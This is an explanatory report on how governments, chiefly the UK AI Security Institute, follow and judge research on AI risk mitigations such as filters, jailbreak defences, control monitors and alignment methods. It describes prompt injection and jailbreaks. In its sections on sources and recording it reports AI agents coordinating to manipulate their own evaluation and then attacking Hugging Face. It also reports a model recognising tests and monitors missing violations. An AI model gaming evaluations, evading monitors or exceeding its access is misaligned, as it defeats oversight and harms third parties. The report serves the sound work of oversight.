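# How governments track research on AI risk mitigations, and whether they should do such research themselves

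## What AI risk mitigations are and which public bodies study them

A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, design most of the mitigations on their own models. They decide which harms to guard against and how, test the mitigations, and choose how much of the test results to publish. Governments have to assess those decisions from outside the companies.

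Suppose a developer tells an official that its new model can find and exploit flaws in a power company's software, but is safe to release because a filter blocks such requests and only vetted customers can switch the filter off. Testing the model's abilities would check only part of that claim. The rest depends on the filter and the vetting, and an official who does not know how filters fail cannot judge whether it is true. It would be unwise to take the claim on trust, because by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

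### The main kinds of mitigation

A safeguard is a technical mitigation against misuse, which is when somebody asks a model for help with a crime. Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's computers and users reach them over the internet. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* (March 2025) sorts safeguards for hosted models into four groups.

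Model-level safeguards change the model itself. For example, the developer trains it further on sample requests and suitable answers until it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. System-level safeguards are added around the model. For example, a second program reads each request and reply and stops the exchange if it detects instructions for a weapon. Access safeguards determine who can use what. A security firm that has proved its identity might use a version that discusses software flaws freely, while the public gets a stricter one. Maintenance safeguards fix problems after release. If a user posts a prompt that gets around the refusals (a "jailbreak"), the developer fixes the flaw it exploits.

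Attacks on an AI system can also come from someone other than its user. A web page may contain hidden instructions for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, to forward its owner's emails. Researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker who can add material to the training data can plant a fault before anyone uses the system.

Alignment methods aim to make the AI system itself reliably act as intended, including by staying within the limits it has been given. This is difficult because developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, and people cannot properly reward an answer that is too hard for them to check. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The theory is that a bad argument is easier to spot when an opponent points out the flaw.

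No one can yet guarantee that a highly capable system will be aligned. Researchers in the related field of AI control therefore assume that the model may be working against its operators, and look for measures that would still hold. In one such measure, a second model checks the code that the first one writes and passes anything suspicious to a human auditor. Ordinary misuse filters are inadequate for this purpose because they are not designed to withstand deliberate subversion by the model. The AI Security Institute expects control methods to become unreliable once models are too capable for human auditors to keep up, and gives this as a reason to work on alignment as well.

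All of these measures depend on protecting the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a developer might limit which employees can copy them and watch for large transfers out of its network. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave insecure weights as one example of how determined people could misuse the AI systems of the time.

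Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Open-weight models have beneficial and defensive uses, but most of the measures above do not work on copies that other people run. Filters on the developer's servers do not cover those copies, and the developer has no accounts to vet or close. If someone later finds a jailbreak, the developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. Refusal training is part of the weights, so copies include it, but users can remove it with some further training. They can also study the model's inner workings to design an attack.

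A decision to publish weights is therefore very hard to reverse. The mitigations that remain afterwards are mostly outside the model and involve making likely targets harder to attack. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran internal hackathons in which frontier AI found over 400 flaws in public-sector software for staff to fix.

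### The documents in which developers make their case

Officials mostly learn about mitigations from documents such as safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which mitigations. It consists largely of conditional promises. For example, a company may promise that if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards are in place. A system card is the developer's report on one model's tests, risks and mitigations, usually published when the model is released.

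A safety case is more demanding than either. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, whereas a developer can fill a system card with test results without arguing that they add up to safety. In the power-company example, the developer would start with a claim, "customers cannot use this model to attack a grid operator", and break it into parts, such as that the filter catches nearly all such requests, that the vetting keeps out impostors, and that staff fix new jailbreaks before anyone can exploit them widely. Each part needs its own evidence, and a reader can see which part is weakest.

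People disagree about how much of this rigour to demand now. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that companies' "if-then commitments" are often vague and thinly justified, but still defended them. He argued that research thorough enough to support polished commitments could take decades, so companies should publish rough ones early and revise them, as they do with products. If he is right, critics would do better to look at how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually settles them, than to complain about a lack of rigour.

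In a *Science* paper summarised in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), twenty-five AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, called on governments to mandate rigorous risk assessments with enforceable consequences. They also proposed safety cases, which aviation already uses, because these put the burden of proof on the developer.

Karnofsky's approach works only if the revisions are improvements, and a company can just as easily use a revision to loosen a promise. An official who accepts this approach therefore has to compare successive versions. On either view, a framework describes what a company intends to do and is not evidence that the measures work.

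### Which public bodies can compel a developer

Of the three bodies that matter most here, only the EU AI Office is a regulator. The EU launched it in early 2024, after passing its AI Act. The office oversees the AI market across the Union, evaluates general-purpose models and has a safety unit (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Under the Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that break the rules.

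Araujo and colleagues contrast the Office with the institutes that the UK, the US and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024. These institutes are technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers.

AISI is the largest example. Its website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's 2023 paper founding the institute stated that it was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would stay the same.

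The AI Security Institute can test leading models before release, but under voluntary agreements. Kyle told The Times in early 2025 that the government would make these mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. The government had not done so by October 2026, when Narayan (2026), the AI minister, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

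An agency that relies on voluntary access to foreign companies' models depends on the foreign government as well as the developers' goodwill. The Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the US from getting access to frontier models, and the minister announced in the same October speech that AISI had resumed its tests, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

Narayan said in that speech that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred technical experts but no equivalent laws to enforce.

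AISI's American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI now voluntarily let CAISI test models before release, and Congress has not given it permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary testing framework and expressly ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The administration finalised that framework in August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave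 no details.

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported the change on 8 November, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already used the new name on 12 October. The change probably follows from a presidential directive that told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

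The Associated Press also found that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. However, NIST has announced a set of practices from the centre, under its new name, for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The centre's mandate is still to persuade. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and a duty to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

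Agencies don't need a developer's goodwill to examine a model with open weights, because anyone can download it. CAISI, for example, needed no agreement to assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for agencies to examine, but also strips away the developer's safeguards.

### From testing models to studying mitigations

These bodies do several kinds of work that are easy to confuse. In capability testing, staff give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how well it does. Following research on mitigations means reading and checking what others publish about filters, monitors or alignment to learn which measures have withstood attack. Doing the research means building such a measure, or trying to break one, and learning firsthand where it fails.

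An agency can be good at testing models and still know little about mitigations. CAISI announced in 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently gave it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing a model without its safeguards is a sensible way to find out what it could do in the worst case, but it cannot show whether those safeguards work.

Evaluation and mitigation research sometimes overlap. A team that attacks a developer's filter is evaluating a product and may also be doing mitigation research, and the 2023 founding paper for AISI placed both under evaluation. Public bodies still differ in emphasis. Of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) set out for CAISI in March of that year, only secure deployment and protection from adversaries are close to mitigation. The other three are domestic adoption of AI, adoption of American AI abroad,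 and competition with China.

Governments were late to start researching AI risk mitigations. In 2021 the researchers Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments systematically measure and monitor the capabilities and effects of AI systems. The first state body of this kind was the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, announced in April 2023. The UK renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the same month the US announced its own institute.

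The British institute's mandate covered safety research from the start, along with evaluation and information exchange. Its founding paper limited that research to work that academia and industry could not or did not pursue. But Araujo and colleagues found in October 2024 that, in practice, evaluations were central to the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes.

In March 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the gap between what AI systems could do and what mitigations could prevent was "growing fast", both for misuse and for the possibility that developers lose control of a highly capable system. AISI had spent the previous year building evaluations, and said it would now scale up technical research to reduce these risks, both by doing the work itself and by paying others to do it. It was hiring for three teams, one for safeguards against misuse, one for control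 and one for alignment.

Twenty months later, AISI's directors were still worried. They wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AISI announced on its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them.

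## How an agency can keep track of mitigation research

To follow research on mitigations, an agency has to settle which decisions the tracking will serve, how to classify mitigations, which sources to read, how to screen them, what to record, and how to brief the people in charge. It makes sense to settle these in order, because an agency that starts by collecting papers can easily end up with a collection that no official uses.

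### Listing the decisions

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, thought their proposal could easily fail in this way. They warned that a government might pay for a "measurement body" with no link to the officials who make policy. They advised starting with small pilot projects, each meeting a need that a particular part of government already has.

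Mitigation research could inform several decisions, each requiring different information. A team about to test a model has to choose which safeguards to attack, so it needs to hear about a new jailbreak method within days. A team drafting a standard needs to know which measures are mature enough to require of every company, but can take months to find out. A funder looks for problems that nobody is working on, so it has to track neglected areas as well as active ones. A minister's adviser mostly wants to know whether mitigations are keeping up with capabilities.

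The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names three ways AISI hopes to have an effect: informing decision-makers (which it calls "state awareness"), turning findings into standards with other governments, and working with developers as a technical partner. An institute of AISI's size can attempt all three. Its American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. An agency that small would do better to choose one or two decisions to inform and track only the research relevant to them.

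The agency can check its list by writing next to each decision who will make it and when. If nobody can name the person, the agency should probably leave that decision off the list.

### Choosing a classification

The agency then needs categories, so that it can find what it has collected and notice what is missing. The broadest ready-made scheme is in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), by a team at MIT and two other institutions. The team gathered 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025 that each listed ways to reduce AI risks, and extracted 831 separate mitigations by hand. The documents included NIST's profile for generative AI, a draft of the EU's code of practice and a Californian bill.

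They began with four of the documents and tried grouping the mitigations in several ways: by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who acts, by the risk addressed, and by whether the measure targets the model or people's behaviour. A combination of life stage and the split between technical and human measures covered the most mitigations. The team then looked for mitigations that did not fit, adjusted the scheme and tried it on a new document. They did this three times. The final scheme has four categories and 23 subcategories, which hold 815 of the 831 mitigations.

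| Category | Examples | Mitigations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Safety committees, risk management, whistleblower protection | 248 | 30% |
| Technical and security | Protecting weights, alignment, limits on model behaviour | 101 | 12% |
| Operational process | Testing, customer vetting, staged release, monitoring | 295 | 36% |
| Transparency and accountability | Documentation, incident reporting, access for outsiders | 171 | 21% |
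| Not classified | "Safety culture", "avoiding hype" | 16 | 2% |

A common set of categories helps agencies and companies exchange information. Saeri and colleagues found that documents used terms such as "red teaming" and "risk management" for quite different activities, carried out by different people. A standards team might therefore adopt the MIT categories unchanged.

But the scheme is too coarse for someone following technical work. Only 101 of the 831 mitigations are technical, and only nine of those concern alignment. All the competing approaches to making a model act as intended share one row. Refusal training, a filter on requests and a monitor for a disobedient model could plausibly share another row, "model safety engineering", although they fail for different reasons. Customer vetting is listed under operational process, separately from the filter it supports, so in the earlier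 example of the power company, an official would have to look in two places to assess one safety claim.

The counts are also easy to misread. Two documents, NIST's profile and a 2023 British government paper, supplied 373 of the 831 items, or about 45%. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 supplied 26. These numbers mostly reflect how finely each drafter divided the subject, and Saeri and colleagues caution that frequently listed mitigations are not necessarily important or widely adopted. They did not assess whether the mitigations work, what they cost or how they interact. Because they drew on frameworks, a new technique would enter the database only after someone had included it in a framework.

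An agency that follows technical work could instead give each mitigation three labels. The first is the threat it addresses, such as a criminal user, a hidden instruction on a web page or the model itself. The second is where it acts, for which AISI's four groups (model, system, access and maintenance) would be enough. The third is the assumption that must hold for it to work.

The label for assumptions takes the most effort and is probably the most valuable. One team at the AI Security Institute already works in a similar way, according to the institute's agenda. It finds out which control measures developers use or expect to use, sketches safety cases to find the gaps, and then builds tests for the capabilities that would defeat each measure. For example, monitors that read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, depend on the model writing down the reasoning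 that matters. If a new model starts to solve hard problems without doing so, an agency with good labels can find every affected mitigation.

An agency can use the finer labels for its own work and also record the MIT category in an extra field, for use when talking to outsiders.

### Adapting methods designed for capabilities

Whittlestone and Clark wrote mainly about the capabilities and effects of AI systems. Some of their methods suit mitigations well and others need changing.

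They proposed using bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to see which topics attract attention and who works on them. This is cheap because AI researchers post most of their papers openly. They suggested combining the counts with test results to guide funding. A topic with many papers and little progress may need targeted support, while one with few papers and quick progress may be a good place to put money. Applied to mitigations, the same approach would help a funder notice, for instance, that dozens of groups study filters and almost nobody studies safeguards for open-weight models. But paper counts don't measure whether filters work, and they omit research that companies don't publish.

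Benchmarks carry over less well. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare systems, such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures for testing image recognition. Attackers, unlike the pictures in ImageNet, change their methods to get past safeguards, so a filter that blocks every jailbreak in last year's collection can still fail against a new one. A fixed test therefore becomes too easy as it ages and makes the safeguard look better than it is.

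An agency can instead measure the effort an attacker needs. AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The comparison is meaningful only if the attackers are about equally skilled each time, so an agency tracking this over time has to keep its methods consistent or record how they changed.

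Whittlestone and Clark also suggested tracking ImageNet results alongside results on deliberately harder versions of it, to see whether reliability was improving as fast as raw ability. An agency could similarly plot the time a jailbreak takes next to a measure of what a jailbroken model could do. One candidate for the second measure is the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. AISI found that this length was doubling every eight months, and later, with newer models, in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The chart would show if one measure had stalled while the other kept rising, but not whether safeguards are adequate, since hours of attack and length of task are different quantities.

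Their remaining method, assessing technical maturity, transfers best to mitigations. They wanted governments to choose a domain, such as medical diagnosis, and establish how far research and deployment had come. An agency could rate each mitigation on a five-stage scale: proposed on paper, shown to work on a small model, shown to work on a frontier model, in use at a developer, and still effective after determined attacks by outsiders. Refusal training is at the fourth stage but not the fifth, because people keep finding ways around it. A standards team could use the scale to avoid requiring a mitigation that exists only in a laboratory.

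An agency tracking mitigations would have to drop one condition in Whittlestone and Clark's proposal. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to company information and expected governments to examine what any customer could buy. This is reasonable for capabilities, because a customer can give a model a hard task and watch what it does. But a customer who sees a filter block one request cannot see how many harmful requests it lets through in a month, how many employees read its alerts, or which better filter the company tried and rejected as too expensive.

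### Choosing sources

Research papers give the most detail about how a mitigation works and how its inventors tested it. But they tend to overrepresent success, since researchers have less reason to write up a method that failed. System cards are less detailed, but they describe mitigations in products that people use. An agency that reads only papers will learn about many methods that no company has adopted.

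Companies usually publish system cards when they release a product, which is increasingly late for an agency tracking safeguards. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter that AISI's directors sent to the prime minister in November 2026. During those months the model may be writing code and running experiments inside the company under safeguards that no public document describes.

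Incident reports cover failures that no developer would choose to demonstrate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the same letter. An official who had filed papers on isolation separately from papers on monitoring would learn from this incident that both can fail at once. But incident reports are haphazard, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed and was willing to admit.

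Expert syntheses save the most time. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, with editions in 2025 and 2026, in which a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the evidence. A new team could start with the latest edition, because specialists have already chosen and weighed the studies, and use its references as a reading list. It should not rely on a synthesis for recent developments. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can manage doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold in a year, and a judgement about safeguards made at the start of that year may no longer hold at the end.

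Developers know things that none of these documents contain. The AI Security Institute's agenda lists "regular discussions with frontier developers and the broader research community" as a way to learn about current and expected control measures. Discussions are especially useful for learning about expected measures, since papers describe work already done. If an engineer mentions that her company plans to replace human review with an automated monitor by the spring, the agency has time to study automated monitors before it has to judge one.

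In talks, the company chooses what to mention, often in confidence, and can stop at any time. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model before release. Both accounts may be true, and together they show that an agency might know one company's safeguards well and another's hardly at all, for reasons unrelated to which company poses the greater risk.

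Even an agency that uses all these sources will miss the work that companies neither publish nor discuss. Companies have good reason to withhold some of it, since a full description of a filter's weaknesses would help people trying to get past it. They withhold other work for commercial reasons, and some results don't seem worth writing up. An agency with no legal power to demand the information can at least keep a list of what it does not know. An entry such as "Company A has not told us how often humans check its monitor's alerts" gives staff a question for the next meeting and keeps readers of the database from taking the missing information as good news.

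A small agency does not need to cover every source itself. It could start with a synthesis and other agencies' published findings, add the system cards of the few companies whose models matter most in its country, and spend any remaining time on talks. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which may help.

### Screening what comes in

Papers need filtering more than any other source because there are so many of them. An agency can search for keywords, which is simple but misses papers that use unusual terms. It can follow the references in known papers and the work of prominent researchers, which is how Saeri and colleagues expanded their initial set of documents. This method reliably finds influential work but rarely finds work by unknown researchers. Or the agency can have a language model read every abstract and flag the ones that seem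 relevant.

Suppose 3,000 papers that might be relevant appear in a month, and 160 of them are about mitigations. If the agency's filter keeps 95% of the relevant papers and 10% of the rest, it passes 152 relevant papers and 284 irrelevant ones, and misses eight. At three minutes each, a person would need about 22 hours to check the 436 papers that pass. A stricter filter that keeps 80% of the relevant papers and 2% of the rest would cut that time by more than half, but it would miss 32 relevant papers.

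| Invented filter | Papers to check | Hours at three minutes each | Relevant papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 150 | 0 |
| Loose (keeps 95% and 10%) | 436 | 22 | 8 |
| Strict (keeps 80% and 2%) | 185 | 9 | 32 |

Which filter is better depends on the decisions at the top of the agency's list. A funder who wants to know which topics get the most research can use a filter that misses 32 papers, provided that it does not miss one topic more than others. A team about to test a safeguard needs those papers, because one of them might describe an attack that breaks the safeguard.

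It is also hard to measure how many relevant papers a filter misses. In the example, the loose filter rejects 2,564 papers, of which eight are relevant. Checking a random 200 of them would take ten hours and, on average, turn up fewer than one relevant paper. A quicker test is to collect papers that staff already know to be relevant and see how many the filter lets through. This will somewhat overstate how well the filter works, because those papers are likely to be prominent and use conventional vocabulary. Including papers that colleagues came across by accident would help reduce this bias.

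This workload will probably grow, because AI systems now do part of the research. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper on automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that carry out alignment research. More than 90% of Anthropic's research work already involves AI substantially, according to Inc. Russia's report on the directors' letter. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. These are the companies' own figures for research in general, and more work by agents does not mean proportionally more papers. If the number of papers in the example rose fivefold, the loose filter would pass 2,180 a month, and checking them would take 109 hours, most of one employee's working month.

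The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the related danger that automated research could advance capabilities so quickly that nobody has time to develop and test mitigations. An agency would then have more papers to track and less time to act on them.

Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract mitigations from documents when they compiled their database. They compared the results with a human's list and found that the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted items, so they did the extraction by hand. The models were more useful for suggesting a category for each mitigation, because a person reviewed every suggestion. Models have improved a good deal since then, so an agency should repeat the comparison with a current one before deciding whether to use it. Two people could do this quickly by reading twenty papers, listing the mitigations they find,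 and comparing their list with the model's.

The agency may not need to read some of the new research. If an automated system produces fifty variations on one filter, the agency can record them together and wait until someone outside the company has tested the best one.

### Recording what the agency learns

An agency could keep one record for each paper or one for each mitigation. Records by paper are quicker to make, but records by mitigation are more useful because they keep the original claim, the later attack on it and the developer's decision to adopt the mitigation anyway in one place. An official who has to judge a filter at short notice needs that history and will not have time to assemble it from separate summaries of papers.

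The MIT database holds an identifier, a name and a description of each mitigation, in the source's own words where possible. Keeping the original wording helps because a paraphrase can turn "reduced" into "prevented". For decision-makers, the record should also state who tested the mitigation, on which model, against what kind of attack and when, whether any developer uses it, and what would make it stop working. It should keep these facts separate from any judgement of how much weight a result deserves, so that later readers can disagree with that judgement.

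In an example from the November letter, as ai-monitor summarises it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known rule violations when it monitored another model, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Mitigation | One AI model checks another's work for rule violations |
| Threat | The model under supervision |
| Where it acts | System |
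| Result | Missed 19% of known violations, or 51% with access to written reasoning |
| Model and date | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Tested by | To be confirmed |
| Origin of the figures | ai-monitor's summary of a letter from AISI's directors |
| Depends on | The monitor not accepting the other model's justifications |
| Ask developers | Do your monitors read the written reasoning, and have you compared results with and without it? |

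The "depends on" entry here is a guess. The monitor may have done worse because the other model's reasoning made its violations look justified, but the figures alone cannot confirm this. The guess is still worth recording, as long as it is marked as one, because it suggests what to test next. The unconfirmed entry is also useful, because the next official to read it will know to find out who ran the test before repeating the number to a minister.

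Records also go out of date. A result on a model that nobody uses any more may or may not still hold, and someone has to re-examine it to find out. The agency could give each entry a review date, and review the entry sooner if a new model undermines the assumption the mitigation depends on.

### Briefing the people who decide

Some briefings should come at regular intervals. One example is AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which first appeared in December 2025. It makes no policy recommendations, and readers can compare editions. Regular reports suit slow decisions such as funding, but a sudden change needs a short message to one person who can act.

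AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote such a message to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. It was four pages long, and the government published it the next day. On the same day, AISI published its technical primer, which explains how companies use AI to build AI and what evidence would help governments keep track of it. Separating the two documents was sensible because the prime minister could read the conclusion in ten minutes, while his officials had the explanation in the primer.

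The letter drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to Inc. Russia. It supported its warning about the limits of current safety techniques with oversight figures that could hardly have come from published papers. According to ai-monitor's report on the letter, around 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 of their transcripts, and people looked at about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. In 85% of runs in AISI's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. A safeguard that works in a test may therefore work differently in use.

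De Zoete and Burnikell said they did not know when AI development would accelerate or by how much, and they acknowledged that many of their figures were the developers' own estimates. They also listed possible obstacles to progress, such as shortages of computing power and training data, and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. But they warned that signs of AI improving itself without human involvement might appear only once the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. This warning is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, though it would be hard to disprove.

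They put the words "highly uncertain" in the same sentence as their main conclusion, and Burnham read that sentence to a committee of MPs on 30 November, as The Straits Times reported. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WSOC-TV, softened the phrase to "though is not certain". The government left it out of its own press release. Briefing writers can help preserve uncertainty by stating it in the sentence that people will quote, because a separate section on limitations is easy to leave out.

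Burnham took several steps after the letter, though it is hard to say how much the letter influenced them. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AISI to publish it and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, where he wants agreement on four principles: that people can control AI systems and step in, that developers are open about risks, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves good ends. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted those calls. It was probably part of a conversation that had been going on for some days.

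He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but the release announced no new legal duty to adopt particular mitigations. AISI's next task is to draft voluntary standards, including one on monitoring frontier models, for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. To write that standard, its staff will need to know which monitoring methods work, at which companies, and under what assumptions.

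Members of Parliament also need briefing, because they examine what ministers do with advice and vote on any law that follows from it. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and that the request "went unconfirmed until this week". A regular public report lets members read the evidence without waiting for a meeting, although it cannot include what developers have told the agency in confidence.

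## How to judge whether a published mitigation works

Suppose a developer's testers send 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the developer reports that its new filter blocked them all. An agency can record that result quickly but needs longer to decide how far to rely on it, because a weak filter could also block every request if the test were easy.

### Questions to ask about a single result

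An official can start by asking which harm the developer wants the filter to reduce. "Biological misuse" could mean misuse by a lone attacker with no training or by a state laboratory, and a filter that stops the lone attacker may barely slow the laboratory. The result is also a count of blocked requests, which doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) similarly cautions that when a model complies with a harmful request in the Institute's tests, its answer may still be inaccurate or of no use to a novice.

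The official should then ask what the developer compared the filter with. If the model would have refused 290 of the 300 requests without any filter, the filter changed the outcome for at most ten. Comparing two versions of a safeguard also takes a larger test than people tend to expect. Kaur (2026) calculated in a preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to reliably detect a fall in the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test set, they would detect that improvement less than a quarter of the time.

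It matters who ran the test. The developer's staff know the filter best but have reason to want it to pass. An outside team has less at stake, but may have had only two days for the test and no information about how the filter works. The official should find out how long the testers had, what access they had, who paid them, and who decided which results to publish.

It matters just as much whether the testers adapted, as real attackers do. A good test report describes what the testers could see after each refusal and whether they could change their approach.

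A filter that blocked every request would also score 300 out of 300, so the official needs to know the filter's drawbacks too. One is that it may refuse legitimate requests. Researchers measure this with harmless prompts that a filter might mistake for dangerous ones, and a public set called XSTest contains 250 of them. Even a 0.5% error rate on a million legitimate requests a day would mean 5,000 wrongful refusals. If staff spent three minutes reviewing each one, the company would need about 31 full-time reviewers. The filter may also slow down every reply, and building it may delay a release.

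How much a filter hinders legitimate users depends on the subject. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but security firms routinely ask about software flaws. The AI Security Institute suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against when few harmless requests resemble it. A good result in biology is therefore weak evidence that a filter for cyber attacks would work.

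Finally, a reader needs to know which model the developer tested, when, and whether customers now use the same model with the same filter. A result from a small research model, or from last year's product, may be weak evidence about the system on sale.

### A ladder of evidence

The answers to these questions help an official place a result on a rough scale of strength of evidence. This differs from a scale of technical maturity, because a company can deploy a filter to millions of users when the only evidence that it works is the company's own laboratory test.

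| Rung | What supports the claim | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Specialists expect the measure to help | Nobody has measured anything |
| Laboratory test | Someone, often the inventor, tries the measure under controlled conditions | The test may be too easy, or the model too old |
| Independent replication | A separate team repeats the test with its own prompts and attackers | Both teams may miss what a real attacker would find |
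| Results in deployment | The measure holds up against real users over time | Failures that nobody notices look like successes |

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is a survey that shows what evidence on the lowest rung can offer. Of the 303 experts invited to rate 27 mitigations, 76 completed the questionnaire. They said how strongly they agreed that each mitigation would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They could also mark a mitigation as technically infeasible, and each chose the ten they thought would work best together.

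Respondents agreed most often that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help (70% to 91%, depending on the risk). Agreement ranged from 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, from 62% to 87% for third-party audits, and from 51% to 84% for filtering inputs and outputs. At least 91% of respondents considered each of the 27 measures feasible.

These percentages measure how many experts agree that a measure would help, not how much it would reduce risk. A filter that 84% of experts think will help may still help only slightly. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This let them compare the measures on their merits, but it left out what an official most needs to know, which is whether a particular company's version works. They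 acknowledged that the assumption may have made the ratings too optimistic, and that the survey did not fully consider costs.

The sample is another reason for doubt, because only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, where people know most about running these measures. About twelve specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but all 76 rated the measures against those risks. Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence if they have all read the same few papers. A survey like this is still useful for choosing what to test first, particularly when no measurements exist.

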